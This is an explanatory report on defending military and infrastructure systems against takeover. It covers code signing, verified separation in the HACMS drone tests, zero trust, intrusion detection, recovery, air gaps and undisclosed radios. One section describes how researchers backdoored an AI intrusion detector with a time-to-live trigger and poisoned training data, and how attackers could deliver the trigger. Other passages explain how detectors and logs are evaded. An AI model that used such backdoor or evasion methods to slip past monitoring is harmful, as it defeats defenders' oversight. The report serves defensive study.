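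Signing model files is still worthwhile because it stops an intruder from swapping the file after training. It also helps against a cruder attack, in which the file itself carries malicious code. Some file formats can contain program code as well as weights, and in February 2024 researchers reported about 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them. An owner can avoid most of this risk by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers.

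### Keeping a breach in one part of the machine

If the infected update will probably get in, the defender next tries to limit what it can do. On an ordinary computer the kernel has access to everything, and a kernel such as Linux has tens of millions of lines of code in which an attacker may find a mistake. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines and does little more than divide the computer into partitions and control what passes between them.

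A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, which is a token that grants access to it. In the drone, the designer could give the camera software one channel for sending pictures to a separate component that handles encryption and checks commands. Only that component would have a channel to the flight computer. The infected camera software could then ruin the pictures or send false ones, but it could not issue a route change.

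How well separation protects the drone depends on which part the attacker infects. If the malicious update replaced the command checker instead of the camera software, separation would offer little protection, because the checker must be allowed to pass on route changes. Designers therefore try to keep such components few and small enough to examine thoroughly.

Engineers can add separation to an existing machine. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how a team did this for the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The team first put the old mission software into a single partition, which by itself made nothing safer. They then split it into several partitions with narrow channels between them and rewrote the most critical parts. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own partition, and the team assumed attackers would break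 into it.

### The HACMS experiment

The Little Bird work was part of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which tested whether *formal methods*, mathematical proofs that a computer can check, could protect real vehicles. At the start, DARPA gave professional attackers six weeks with each vehicle and access to its documents and source code. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands. They also gained enough control of the Little Bird to crash it or fly it anywhere.

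The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that its programs could not read or write memory outside their own areas. Many break-ins exploit such access. They also proved that the software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The seL4 developers had separately proved that their kernel's code matched its specification, and that no program could gain more access than the system's configuration allowed.

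The attackers tried again with another six weeks, the design documents and all the source code, but could not break into the quadcopter by radio. In the next round, DARPA gave them full administrator rights in the partition that ran the camera software on both the quadcopter and the Little Bird. The infected update in the drone example would give an attacker roughly the same access. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers destroyed the quadcopter's camera application in mid-flight but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight of either vehicle. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

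The failed six-week attack is the best public evidence that a defence can hold after malicious code starts running. The attackers had more information than most real enemies would. However, it is weaker evidence that the defence would hold against a state that might spend years on the problem. The people who describe the results also ran the programme or built the software.

The proofs also covered less than DARPA implies when it says its tools can prove the absence of exploitable flaws across nearly all military systems. DARPA says the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods. But much of the new code was in a language that rules out memory errors and crashes, and using such a language does not show that a program does its job correctly. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the link between the proofs about the kernel and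 the security of the whole vehicle remained informal.

The researchers excluded physical attacks and jamming from the experiment, and they assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that nobody could guess the encryption keys. A 2019 presentation on seL4, *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, lists further gaps in the kernel's proof at that time: its start-up code, the detailed behaviour of the memory hardware, and timing leaks, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. Such gaps can matter in practice. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let programs read data across boundaries the hardware was supposed to enforce.

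A proof also can't determine whether a command is wise. The quadcopter acts on every valid message, so it would obey a disloyal operator or a thief with the right key. The team later added a proven limit on where the vehicles could fly. In the final demonstration, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the Little Bird leave its permitted area. Such a limit would keep the drone in the example from crossing the border even if the attacker had infected its command-checking component, as long as the attacker couldn't also alter the limit.

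### Anti-tamper hardware

HACMS did not address attackers with physical access, but enemies can capture drones. Anti-tamper hardware is meant to make a captured machine hard to read or alter. Designers encrypt the stored software, keep the keys inside a chip, and surround the chip with sensors that erase the keys if someone drills into the chip or changes its voltage. The hardware can also make it harder to replace the root of trust with one that accepts the enemy's signatures.

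A captured drone would not normally give the enemy the supplier's signing key, because the drone needs only the public key. But it may contain the keys that protect its radio commands, and if the whole fleet shares those keys, losing one drone would expose every aircraft. Anti-tamper hardware depends on its sensors detecting the intrusion and on the enemy being unable to make many failed attempts. An enemy with enough captured drones and a good laboratory may eventually get past it, so it is better understood as a way to delay the enemy.

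### Zero trust on a weapon

*Zero trust* rules require a system to verify every request for access, even one from inside its own network. Under these rules, the drone's mission computer would accept an update through the maintenance port only if the laptop and the technician each proved their identity and that technician was allowed to update that aircraft. Zero trust would also have helped at the Polish heat plant, which attackers reached because any device on a private network could contact any other.

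A zero-trust system would accept the infected update because an authorised technician delivered it, but it could still limit the damage. The backdoor in Orion had to contact an outside server for instructions, and CISA reported that some users avoided further harm because their firewalls blocked the connection.

These rules work only if nobody has stolen the technician's credentials and the drone can check those credentials even when it has no link to headquarters. Many industrial controllers can't check identities and will execute any correctly formatted command, so their owners have to place a gateway in front of them that checks who is sending it.

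The effects of these defences on the three versions of the update are as follows.

| Defence | Unsigned | Signed with a stolen key | Signed after an infected build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and code signing | Stop it | Let it run until the owner revokes the key | Let it run |
| List of exact fingerprints | Stops it | Stops it if the owner confirms releases separately | Lets it run |
| Independent rebuild from clean source | Not needed | Reveals a mismatch | Reveals a mismatch |
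| Separation | Confines it to the camera software | Confines it to the camera software | Confines it to the camera software |
| Anti-tamper hardware | No direct effect | Can prevent the key's theft | No direct effect |
| Zero trust | Stops a sender without access | Stops a sender without access | Admits it, but can block outside contacts |

### How much of this is in place

Governments rarely say which weapons have secure boot or separated computers. The public evidence is mostly American and describes contracts, tests and plans more than the defences. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to handle security updates properly, but it exempts products made solely for defence.

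A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. In 2021 GAO examined five weapons programmes and found that three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Five programmes are too few to give a rate for the whole Pentagon, but among the services, only the Air Force had given its programmes detailed guidance on writing such requirements. The Army issued its own in 2022. Navy officials said in May 2026 that they expected to finish theirs, which will also affect the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO recommended it.

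In tests that GAO reviewed in 2018, the Pentagon's own teams got into weapons systems by guessing passwords or using factory-set ones. Testing has not clearly improved since. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed cybersecurity assessments before the milestones those assessments should inform. Of 19 programmes on a faster route for building prototypes, only four had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving on, compared with three of 12 the year before. Some others planned to test later, but flaws are harder and more expensive to fix once a design is finished.

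Most of the weapons programmes also had no zero trust strategy, though more were applying its principles than in 2025. The Pentagon wants all its IT organisations to adopt zero trust by 2027. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four IT programmes had not planned for this stronger defence. Separate guidance for weapons is still to come. Some weapons programmes told GAO that they needed no strategy because their weapon had no network connection. This is a poor reason, because the virus in the Little Bird test arrived on a USB stick.

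The Pentagon is doing more to secure its suppliers' own networks. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a certification scheme that the department is phasing in over three years from November 2025. Many of the about 200,000 companies the department relies on will have to show that they protect sensitive government information. This may make it harder to infect a supplier's build system, but the scheme does not certify that the software suppliers deliver is safe.

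The United States Congress ordered the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide security policy for AI in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The annual defence act containing the section became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026. The policy had to cover threats including tampering with models, malicious code in model files, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers. The department also had to review its existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026, but the section does not require it to publish the report. The section also leaves the choice of defences to the department, so a policy could comply without making anyone sign a model file.

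### Cost and old equipment

In *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024), the Army official then responsible for software policy argues against protecting everything equally, because every safeguard adds expense and delay. The Army was therefore designing three levels of protection for AI, with the strongest defences for the models whose compromise would do the most harm. The principle is reasonable, but it requires officials to judge that harm correctly. They may underestimate it for a tool that sorts maintenance records, for example, if an attacker could use the tool to reach other systems.

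Proving code correct is especially laborious. Writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more, with about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, proving the 392 million lines in Cesarano and Monperrus's collection would take more than 400,000 person-years, though some other verified programs needed much less work per line. Fisher and colleagues instead recommend proving only the few parts on which everything else depends. Even this needs specialists, and in GAO's 2026 assessment, 37 of the 48 weapons programmes asked about staffing reported cuts.

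Older equipment may need new hardware, because a software update can't add a root of trust to a processor made without one. The HACMS researchers replaced the quadcopter's processor with a more powerful one before they rewrote its code. The Air Force plans to fly the B-52 bomber, a 1950s design, through the 2050s, and is giving it new radars and engines. This would be a natural time to improve the security of its computers, but both programmes plan to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production begins.

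The Little Bird shows that engineers can retrofit some existing machines without starting from scratch. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that the method can cost less than traditional testing, but the method's developers wrote the paper, and the claim applies to systems whose safety depends mainly on keeping parts separate. A drone that uses AI may not be such a system. Its designers can isolate the vision model in its own partition, but if the drone steers by the model's output, an error in that output will still send it the wrong way.

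## How a compromised system is detected and recovered

The infected camera update in the drone example passed every signature check, so the drone's owner would have to detect it from what the code changed or did. Defenders can look for code already known to be malicious, software that differs from the approved version, unusual behaviour, or readings that don't match physical conditions.

### Known malicious code

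Antivirus companies collect malicious programs and extract from each one a *signature*, a pattern that identifies it, such as a sequence of bytes. (This is unrelated to the cryptographic signatures on software updates.) A scanner on the customer's computer compares files with the company's list of signatures. The check is fast and rarely flags a harmless file, but it can't find a program that nobody has catalogued.

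Chinese hackers who broke into the *New York Times* in 2012 installed 45 pieces of custom malware over three months, and the newspaper reported that its antivirus software identified only one. This is one old case, and current products also use other methods. But an attacker can still buy the product the target uses and alter a program until the scanner no longer detects it.

### Changed software

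*Integrity measurement* checks software for any change, including changes no one has seen before. As a computer starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of each program before running it and adds this to a record in a security chip. Nothing can remove an entry until the next restart, so a malicious program can't hide that it loaded.

In *attestation*, a second computer sends a random number with a request for that record. The chip signs the number and the record together, so an infected machine can't reuse an old, clean report. A headquarters could require a clean report from the drone before giving it a mission.

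The scheme depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret. In 2019 Daniel Moghimi and colleagues showed that the time some security chips took to make a signature varied slightly, and that these variations revealed the key. They recovered a key from Intel's version in four to 20 minutes. Intel issued a fix, but anyone who stole a drone's attestation key this way could make an infected drone report that its software was clean.

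Like secure boot, attestation doesn't detect the infected camera update, because the owner has approved it. Neither method detects an attacker hijacking a clean program after it has loaded.

### Unusual behaviour

Other detectors monitor what a system does. Some learn only what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, while others learn from labelled examples of attacks and normal activity. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on labelled records of traffic from a simulated company under attack. Each record summarised one exchange between two computers. The detector caught about 91% of the malicious records and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the harmless ones.

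Vehicles need a different kind of detection because their onboard computers share wires called a data bus. On the CAN bus, common in cars and trucks, messages don't identify their sender, so an infected radio can imitate the brake computer. But the messages are sent at very regular intervals, and every computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow. Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin of the University of Michigan used these clock errors to recognise senders, and in 2016 reported a false-alarm rate of 0.055% in tests that included real vehicles. Two years later, another team evaded this kind of detector by adjusting the timing of its fake messages to match the computer it was imitating. Checking the timing also doesn't help if the brake computer itself is infected, because its false messages come from the right sender.

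### Intruders who look like staff

Behaviour monitoring works badly against an intruder who behaves like an employee. The best-documented example is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group in American infrastructure networks. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with allied agencies, describes the group's usual method. Volt Typhoon gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall and obtains an administrator's password. It then copies the database that stores everyone's passwords in scrambled form, and probably unscrambles them on its own computers.

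After that it logs in with stolen passwords. It uses Windows' own administration tools, so a scanner looking for known malicious code has little to find, and it deletes selected logs. In some cases it may have avoided using the stolen passwords outside office hours. The agencies saw signs that it had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. At one organisation it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords up to date.

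In one confirmed case, the group reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second. The agencies have high confidence that it wants to be able to disrupt equipment in a crisis, but the activity they describe so far is almost all spying, such as exploring networks and collecting passwords and documents. A group with valid administrator passwords might need very little time to go from spying to partial control. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* says that Australia's infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower than to the United States.

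Even this group left traces. Copying the password database can create entries in a Windows log that lasts longer than the main security log, and clearing the security log also creates an entry. CISA advises investigating every time the log is cleared, because administrators rarely have a reason to clear it. It also suggests looking for users who log in from two distant places within a short time. But it warns that many organisations have no record of what is normal on their networks, so they can't tell what is unusual.

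Salt Typhoon, a different Chinese group, is known mainly for breaking into telephone companies. It also spent about nine months, from March to December 2024, in the network of one US state's Army National Guard. The breach became public when a transparency group obtained a Department of Homeland Security memo through a freedom of information request, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Salt Typhoon’ hackers infiltrated National Guard, had 9 months of access*. The hackers took maps and data traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state, according to Reuters' *US National Guard unit was ‘extensively’ hacked by Salt Typhoon in 2024*. The stolen data included those other networks' administrator credentials and diagrams, according to the memo as quoted in Defense One (2025). None of these accounts describes the group giving commands to any system, so this too was spying,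 but it exposed dozens of networks that the group may never have entered.

### Readings that contradict each other

Independent physical measurements can expose an attacker who controls the screen. If the screen lists a pump as off while a separate meter shows it drawing current, one of them is wrong. Stuxnet's replayed readings fooled the engineers at Natanz, but a vibration sensor with its own wiring and dial would not have shown those false readings.

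Researchers tested this approach in a 2017 competition in which seven teams looked for seven attacks on a simulated city water network. In some attacks, the intruder falsified readings to hide the damage. The winning team calculated how water should flow through the pipes, compared this with the reported data, and detected all seven attacks. Results would probably be worse in a real water network, where pipes leak and sensors drift.

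The method can't detect a spy who doesn't tamper with the pumps, or a change small enough to look like normal error. It also fails if the attacker can falsify every reading it uses, so the independent sensor should not share a network with the display.

The nearest equivalent for a targeting model is to have analysts search a random sample of the original video without the model's yellow boxes. Suppose a backdoor makes the model miss one vehicle in 1,000. Analysts who check 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that the model missed because of the backdoor. They would still have to distinguish that miss from the model's ordinary mistakes.

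### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a government network records 10 million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the detector's two rates are both better than the detector in the Høyheim study achieved.

True alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

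An alarm therefore has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being real. At five minutes per alarm, the owner would need more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts to check them all. Catching every malicious event instead of 99% would hardly change the workload, but cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would remove 9,000 false alarms a day.

Laboratory results can hide the problem because the test data contain so many attacks. About 3% of the records in Høyheim and colleagues' data were malicious, and at that proportion more than four in five of their detector's alarms would be correct. On the imaginary government network, the same detector would raise about nine true alarms and 52,000 false ones. They cite a 2022 study of security analysts' views titled *99% False Positives*. That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. It is also easier to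 understand why the weapons operators in GAO's tests ignored an alarm that was always red.

False alarms can also far outnumber real detections when a government screens its staff. Suppose it has one million cleared staff, 100 of them malicious, and a method that flags 90% of the malicious staff and 1% of the loyal ones. It would flag 90 malicious people and about 10,000 loyal ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be malicious. These false alarms can damage careers, which is more serious than the five minutes wasted by a false alarm about a file transfer.

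Combining independent signals makes it much more likely that an alarm is real. If a second detector with the same error rates examines the flagged network events, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only about 10 false alarms remain beside nearly 10 true ones. But independence is hard to arrange. An engineer who repairs a server from a hotel at 3 a.m. may set off alarms about the time, the place and the commands, all for one innocent reason. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 5,000 false alarms remain.

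The owner can also narrow the search. Perhaps only 20,000 of the day's events involve administrators using the targeting software, but eight of the 10 malicious events are among them. Watching only those events would produce about eight true alarms and 20 false ones, but would miss the other two malicious events.

Another way is to investigate in stages, starting with the checks that take the least effort. In the staff example, a review of records might clear 95% of the loyal people under suspicion and 10% of the malicious ones. Investigators would then interview the remaining 81 malicious people and about 500 loyal ones, but 19 of the original 100 malicious people would have been missed.

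Finally, an intruder usually causes several alarms, so it helps to group alarms by account. If 10,000 false alarms a day fell at random on 100,000 accounts, five would fall on the same account in one day only about once every four months. In practice, false alarms aren't random, because one faulty device can cause hundreds, but analysts can learn to recognise such devices.

### Detectors as targets

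Monitoring tools can provide a view of much of a network, which makes them useful to intruders. The SolarWinds attackers compromised one such tool, Orion, and CISA reports that Volt Typhoon used a victim's traffic-monitoring server to relay its own communications.

A detector that uses AI can also have a backdoor. In the Høyheim study, a Norwegian-led team built one to see how well it would work. Every internet packet carries a number called its time to live. Each router reduces the number by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. In the team's data, the highest time-to-live value in each record was between 62 and 64. The team changed this value to 66 in 1% of the training records and labelled the malicious records among these as harmless.

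The poisoned detector still caught 91.34% of ordinary malicious traffic, so a routine test would have found nothing wrong. It caught only 5.19% of malicious traffic with a time to live of 66, and none when the trigger used both the highest and lowest values. Attackers could easily deliver this trigger because they set the time to live on the packets they send and would only have to allow for the routers in between. They could poison the training data by uploading a doctored collection to a public website or by bribing a company that labels data.

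The team then looked for the backdoor by calculating how much each part of a record contributed to a "harmless" verdict. The poisoned records formed a separate group, all with a time to live of 66. The team removed the connections through which the time to live influenced these verdicts, which brought detection back to about 91%, with or without the trigger.

This repair worked much better than most of those on language models, but the detector has only about 10,500 weights, while even a small language model has billions. The method needs data that contain the trigger, and it can't distinguish a planted backdoor from a shortcut the model learned on its own. Høyheim and colleagues also planted the backdoors themselves, in a single simulated dataset. They say a fairer test would have outsiders plant them.

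An owner can reduce the damage from a corrupted detector by running a second one trained on different data, or by keeping simple fixed rules alongside it. Even a crude rule that flags unfamiliar time-to-live values would have caught this trigger. It also helps to store copies of the logs on a separate machine where the network's administrators can't delete them. Investigators can then search old traffic again with a clean detector.

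### Search teams and mock attacks

Human teams look for what automated tools miss. A *hunt team* assumes that an intruder is already inside and searches for traces such as a copied password database. That assumption is reasonable for defence networks. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, wrote in its review of 2022 that years of its assessments had confirmed it. Red teams stage attacks to test whether the defenders notice and how they respond.

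According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers more than 70 cyber assessments, red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. The report also says the teams need more resources, so their difficulty may be partly due to shortages as well as better defences. It gives no success rates that would separate the two causes. In a nuclear command exercise, the defenders improved measurably, particularly at combining sensor data from several networks. Crews on Navy ships also reported more incidents during mock attacks, which DOT&E credits to the specialist defenders who worked with them.

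The response to a detected attack seems weaker than detection itself. DOT&E found gaps in how commands report incidents, share intelligence and send out Cyber Protection Teams, the military's specialist defenders. Nine other missions tested physical security, and at several sites the testers found that an adversary who got into the building could also get into the network.

The office judged six of the 12 systems it could assess in fiscal 2025 survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Cyber weaknesses were the main cause of the failures, but survivability also covers physical attack. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend.

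Mock attacks remain gentler than real ones because commanders don't want them to ruin an expensive exercise. Some tests also produce too little evidence to judge a system's security. The Air Force's testers collected only surveys on DCAPES, a system for planning deployments, so the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, could not judge how well it would survive a cyberattack. The Air Force still approved it for full use in December 2024. DOT&E also had too little data to say whether US Cyber Command's systems would keep working under attack. In 2025, the office was still developing methods for testing AI.

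The problem could get worse. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a GAO warning that new weapons may reach troops faster than the test office can check them.

### Getting control back

Detection alone does not end a takeover. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the owner can do next and how quickly.

CISA advises victims of Volt Typhoon to start by disconnecting the network from the internet. It cautions that victims need to know all their connections to do this without disrupting critical work, which will be difficult for a department that can't list its own equipment. An owner who wants to study the intruder may prefer to quietly reduce the stolen accounts' permissions, but that would be a poor choice while the intruder is directing a weapon. Isolation also can't stop code that, like Stuxnet, already contains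 its instructions.

If cutting connections stops the system from doing its job, people have to take over. In December 2015 hackers switched off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Utility workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them.

A headquarters that loses its targeting software may no longer have the staff who once did the work by hand. Practicing for such a loss should help, though it won't replace those staff. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported in 2020 that commands that regularly trained under simulated cyberattack were better at sustaining their critical missions. The simulated attacks and assessments generally added $400,000 to $800,000 to an exercise costing $8 million to $18 million.

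Designers can also build some recovery into the machine. DTE&A, the Pentagon's office for tests during development, wants weapons to report a cyber problem in enough detail for a person or another machine to deal with it during the mission. For the drone, that could mean shutting down the camera software and flying home on the flight computer alone.

The owner then has to make the intruder's stolen passwords useless. Because Volt Typhoon routinely copies the whole password database, CISA tells victims to assume that every password was stolen and to reset every account. One hidden Windows account protects the digital tickets that let users move between services. Its password must be reset twice because Windows also keeps the previous one. After only one reset, an intruder with the old password may still be able to forge tickets.

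After a breach, encryption keys need replacing as well as passwords. Routers and firewalls store these keys, along with their settings, in configuration files, which Salt Typhoon collects. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks* reports that the group stole such files from several American organisations in early 2024, and that someone later used at least one of them to break into another government agency. After the National Guard intrusion, the other states therefore had good reason to change their administrator passwords, even if they found no intruder in their own networks.

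### When the clean copy is infected

To remove malicious code, the owner wipes the affected machines and restores them from a copy made before the attack. The smaller Polish heat plant recovered this way. Many attackers try to destroy the backups first, so GovLoop's *Protecting the Pentagon* recommends keeping copies that nobody can alter or delete. Its author works for Rubrik, which sells backup systems, but the advice is sound.

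A backup that can't be altered will still contain malicious code if the system was already infected when the backup was made. Suppose the owner keeps a year of backups and discovers an intruder who arrived nine months ago. Only the oldest three months of backups are safe, and restoring one would lose at least nine months of work. If the intruder arrived more than a year ago, no backup is safe. The owner may also get the date wrong, because the first trace investigators find may not be the intruder's first action.

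One solution is for the owner to reinstall programs from the suppliers' original releases and take only data from the recent backup. This fails if a supplier's release was infected, as with Orion. The data may also need checking.

If somebody swapped an AI system's model file, restoring the signed original is enough. If the training data were poisoned, the owner needs a clean version of the data to train a replacement, so GovLoop advises keeping old training and test data as well. Retraining is practical for a small model that a ministry trained itself, but an army that uses a commercial chatbot would have to wait for the supplier.

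Malicious code can also survive in *firmware*, the software stored in a machine's chips that runs before the operating system. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malicious code that a Russian-linked group had put into the firmware of a victim's computer. Neither reinstalling Windows nor replacing the hard disk removed it. CISA advises checking the settings that network devices load at startup, and updating the devices' firmware if anything has changed. But infected firmware may control the update process, and could report a successful update while leaving the malicious code in place.

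Sometimes it is safest to replace the hardware. In 2023 Barracuda, an American security company, told customers to discard infected email-filtering devices because suspected Chinese spies had kept their access despite the company's repairs. An office can replace an email filter in days, but replacing the processors in a fleet of aircraft could take years. Damaged firmware can also force a replacement. The hackers in Ukraine overwrote the firmware in devices that linked substations to their control centres, and more than two months later those centres were still not fully working.

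The last step is to reconnect the system. CISA says this depends on senior leaders' confidence in the clean-up, and warns that investigators may find more to remove along the way. During a war, those leaders would have to weigh the chance that an intruder is still inside against the harm of another day without the system.

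## What blocking signals can and cannot protect

An owner who suspects that an intruder is still inside a system may leave it disconnected. This is one form of signal blocking, a term people use for three different measures. *Shielding* surrounds a room or device with metal so that radio signals can't enter or leave. *Isolation* removes or restricts a system's connections to other computers. *Jamming* transmits noise so that a receiver can't make out a radio signal.

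Shielding and isolation mainly weaken the first premise of the takeover argument, because an attacker with no route to a system can't send it commands. They also hinder spying, since stolen data has no way out. Jamming by the owner weakens the fourth premise, because it breaks the link through which somebody is steering a vehicle. Enemies use jamming too, but jamming alone disrupts a system without letting them direct it.

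### Code that needs no orders

None of these measures stops malicious code that, like Stuxnet, is already inside and carries its own instructions. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, starting at a time written into its code. Specialists call this kind of code a *logic bomb*.

The trigger can also be a place or a condition. In the example of the drone with the infected camera update, the code could wait until the navigation receiver showed that the drone was near the border. It could also wait until the drone had received no commands for ten minutes, in which case blocking the drone's signals would activate the code.

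Isolation still stops the attacker from changing the plan, collecting stolen files or finding out whether such code worked. But it also makes the machine harder for its owner to monitor and delays its security updates.

### Shielding

A radio wave that hits a metal wall moves the electrons in the metal, and their movement produces a wave that cancels most of the original on the far side. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB cuts the power by a factor of ten, so a 60 dB shield lets through a millionth of the power. The weak points are doors, windows, air vents and cables. A wave can leak through a gap that is not much smaller than its wavelength, which is about 12 centimetres for ordinary Wi-Fi, and a cable can carry a signal through the wall.

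Shielding also keeps signals in. Computers give off faint radio waves, and a listener nearby may be able to reconstruct some of the data from them, so intelligence agencies shield the rooms where they handle secrets. Shielding is much less useful for a vehicle that takes orders by radio, such as a drone, because designers can shield its electronics but have to leave the antenna outside the shield to receive those orders.

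### Air gaps and one-way links

A *one-way link*, also called a data diode, is a less drastic measure than an air gap. It lets data travel in only one direction. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other. No software fault can reverse the flow, because the receiving end has no light source.

What a one-way link protects depends on its direction. A power plant can use one to send readings to an office, and neither the office staff nor an intruder there can send a command back. A secret intelligence network usually needs the opposite, a link that lets reports in and nothing out. This protects confidentiality, but it lets in a forged report as easily as a real one.

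Many air gaps are also less complete than their owners suggest. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that many data-centre operators use air gaps to separate building controls from their office networks, but that staff often cross the gap to share data, using USB devices, software interfaces or web portals. If people can reach a control network through a web portal, it is not effectively air-gapped.

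### What people carry across the gap

Even behind a real air gap, a system needs maps, updates and new models, and somebody has to bring them in. A flash drive infected American military networks this way in 2008. Owners can disable unused ports and require all files to pass through a separate scanning computer, but the scanner will miss malicious code that nobody has catalogued.

A maintenance laptop may be more dangerous than a drive. It runs its own programs, it often holds the passwords for the equipment it services, and a contractor may connect it to a hotel network one evening and a closed control system the next morning. The system's owner can require a laptop that never leaves the site, but the contractor still has to bring in new software from outside, and that software may be infected even if its signature is valid.

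Researchers have also shown in laboratories that malicious code can leak data from an isolated computer by varying its radio emissions, sound, light or heat. The code has to be on the computer already, and a receiver generally has to be close by. Most of these leaks are slow. At an illustrative 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second to leak, while a one-terabyte model file would take about 250 years. Such leaks are therefore a greater risk to keys and passwords than to models. Most publicly known attacks on air-gapped networks have relied on removable drives, which are easier to use.

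### Radios the buyer did not ask for

Equipment can still communicate after its owner disconnects every cable if it contains an undisclosed radio. In May 2025, Reuters reported (in a story republished by TechCentral) that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. Inverters connect solar panels to the grid, and most allow remote access for maintenance. Power companies use firewalls to prevent inverters from communicating directly with China, but a hidden cellular radio could bypass the firewall. One source said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

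The evidence for this is thin. It came from two people, unnamed by Reuters, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Reuters couldn't determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the article was "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*). The US Department of Energy told Reuters that undocumented functions may not reflect malicious intent, but that buyers need to know what they are getting. That seems right, because a manufacturer might leave a radio in a product only because it uses the same circuit board in several models, and the radio would still be a way in for anyone who learned how to use it.

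Governments have acted anyway because of the possible harm. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission has barred the use of EU funds for Chinese inverters, though member states can still buy them with their own money and existing ones can stay. Chinese manufacturers have supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar power. Christoph Podewils, who heads an association of European solar manufacturers, told DW that control of roughly 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption. Experts quoted by Reuters put the figure at 3 to 4 gigawatts. Neither estimate comes with a published calculation, and Podewils's members would gain from a ban. DW found no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

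The House Homeland Security Committee (2024) and another congressional committee similarly said that some cranes at American ports, made by the Chinese state-owned company ZPMC, had cellular modems that the ports had not requested and that did not appear in the contracts. This is stronger evidence than the inverter story because the committees named the manufacturer. But they wrote that the modems were meant to collect data on how the equipment was used, and The Record noted that their report did not specify exactly what the modems were. Their warning that ZPMC "could, if desired" serve China's military describes a capability, not something the company has done. According to SecurityWeek, the committees advised ports to disconnect the modems and install monitoring software.

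A Norwegian test of electric buses is the best documented of these cases, although the remote access it examined was an ordinary maintenance feature. Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested a new Chinese bus made by Yutong and an older Dutch one inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong could reach the control system for the bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, it could stop the bus. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates remotely, so it did not have this problem. A Yutong spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company uses the buses' data only for maintenance and improvement, which addresses spying but not Ruter's main concern, control of the bus.

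Ruter found that the bus had only one route in and out of its critical functions, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter is also setting up a delay on incoming updates so that it can inspect them first. This lets it keep remote maintenance while preventing the manufacturer from changing a bus without warning, as long as the inspectors can recognise a harmful update.

### The SL5 draft for AI facilities

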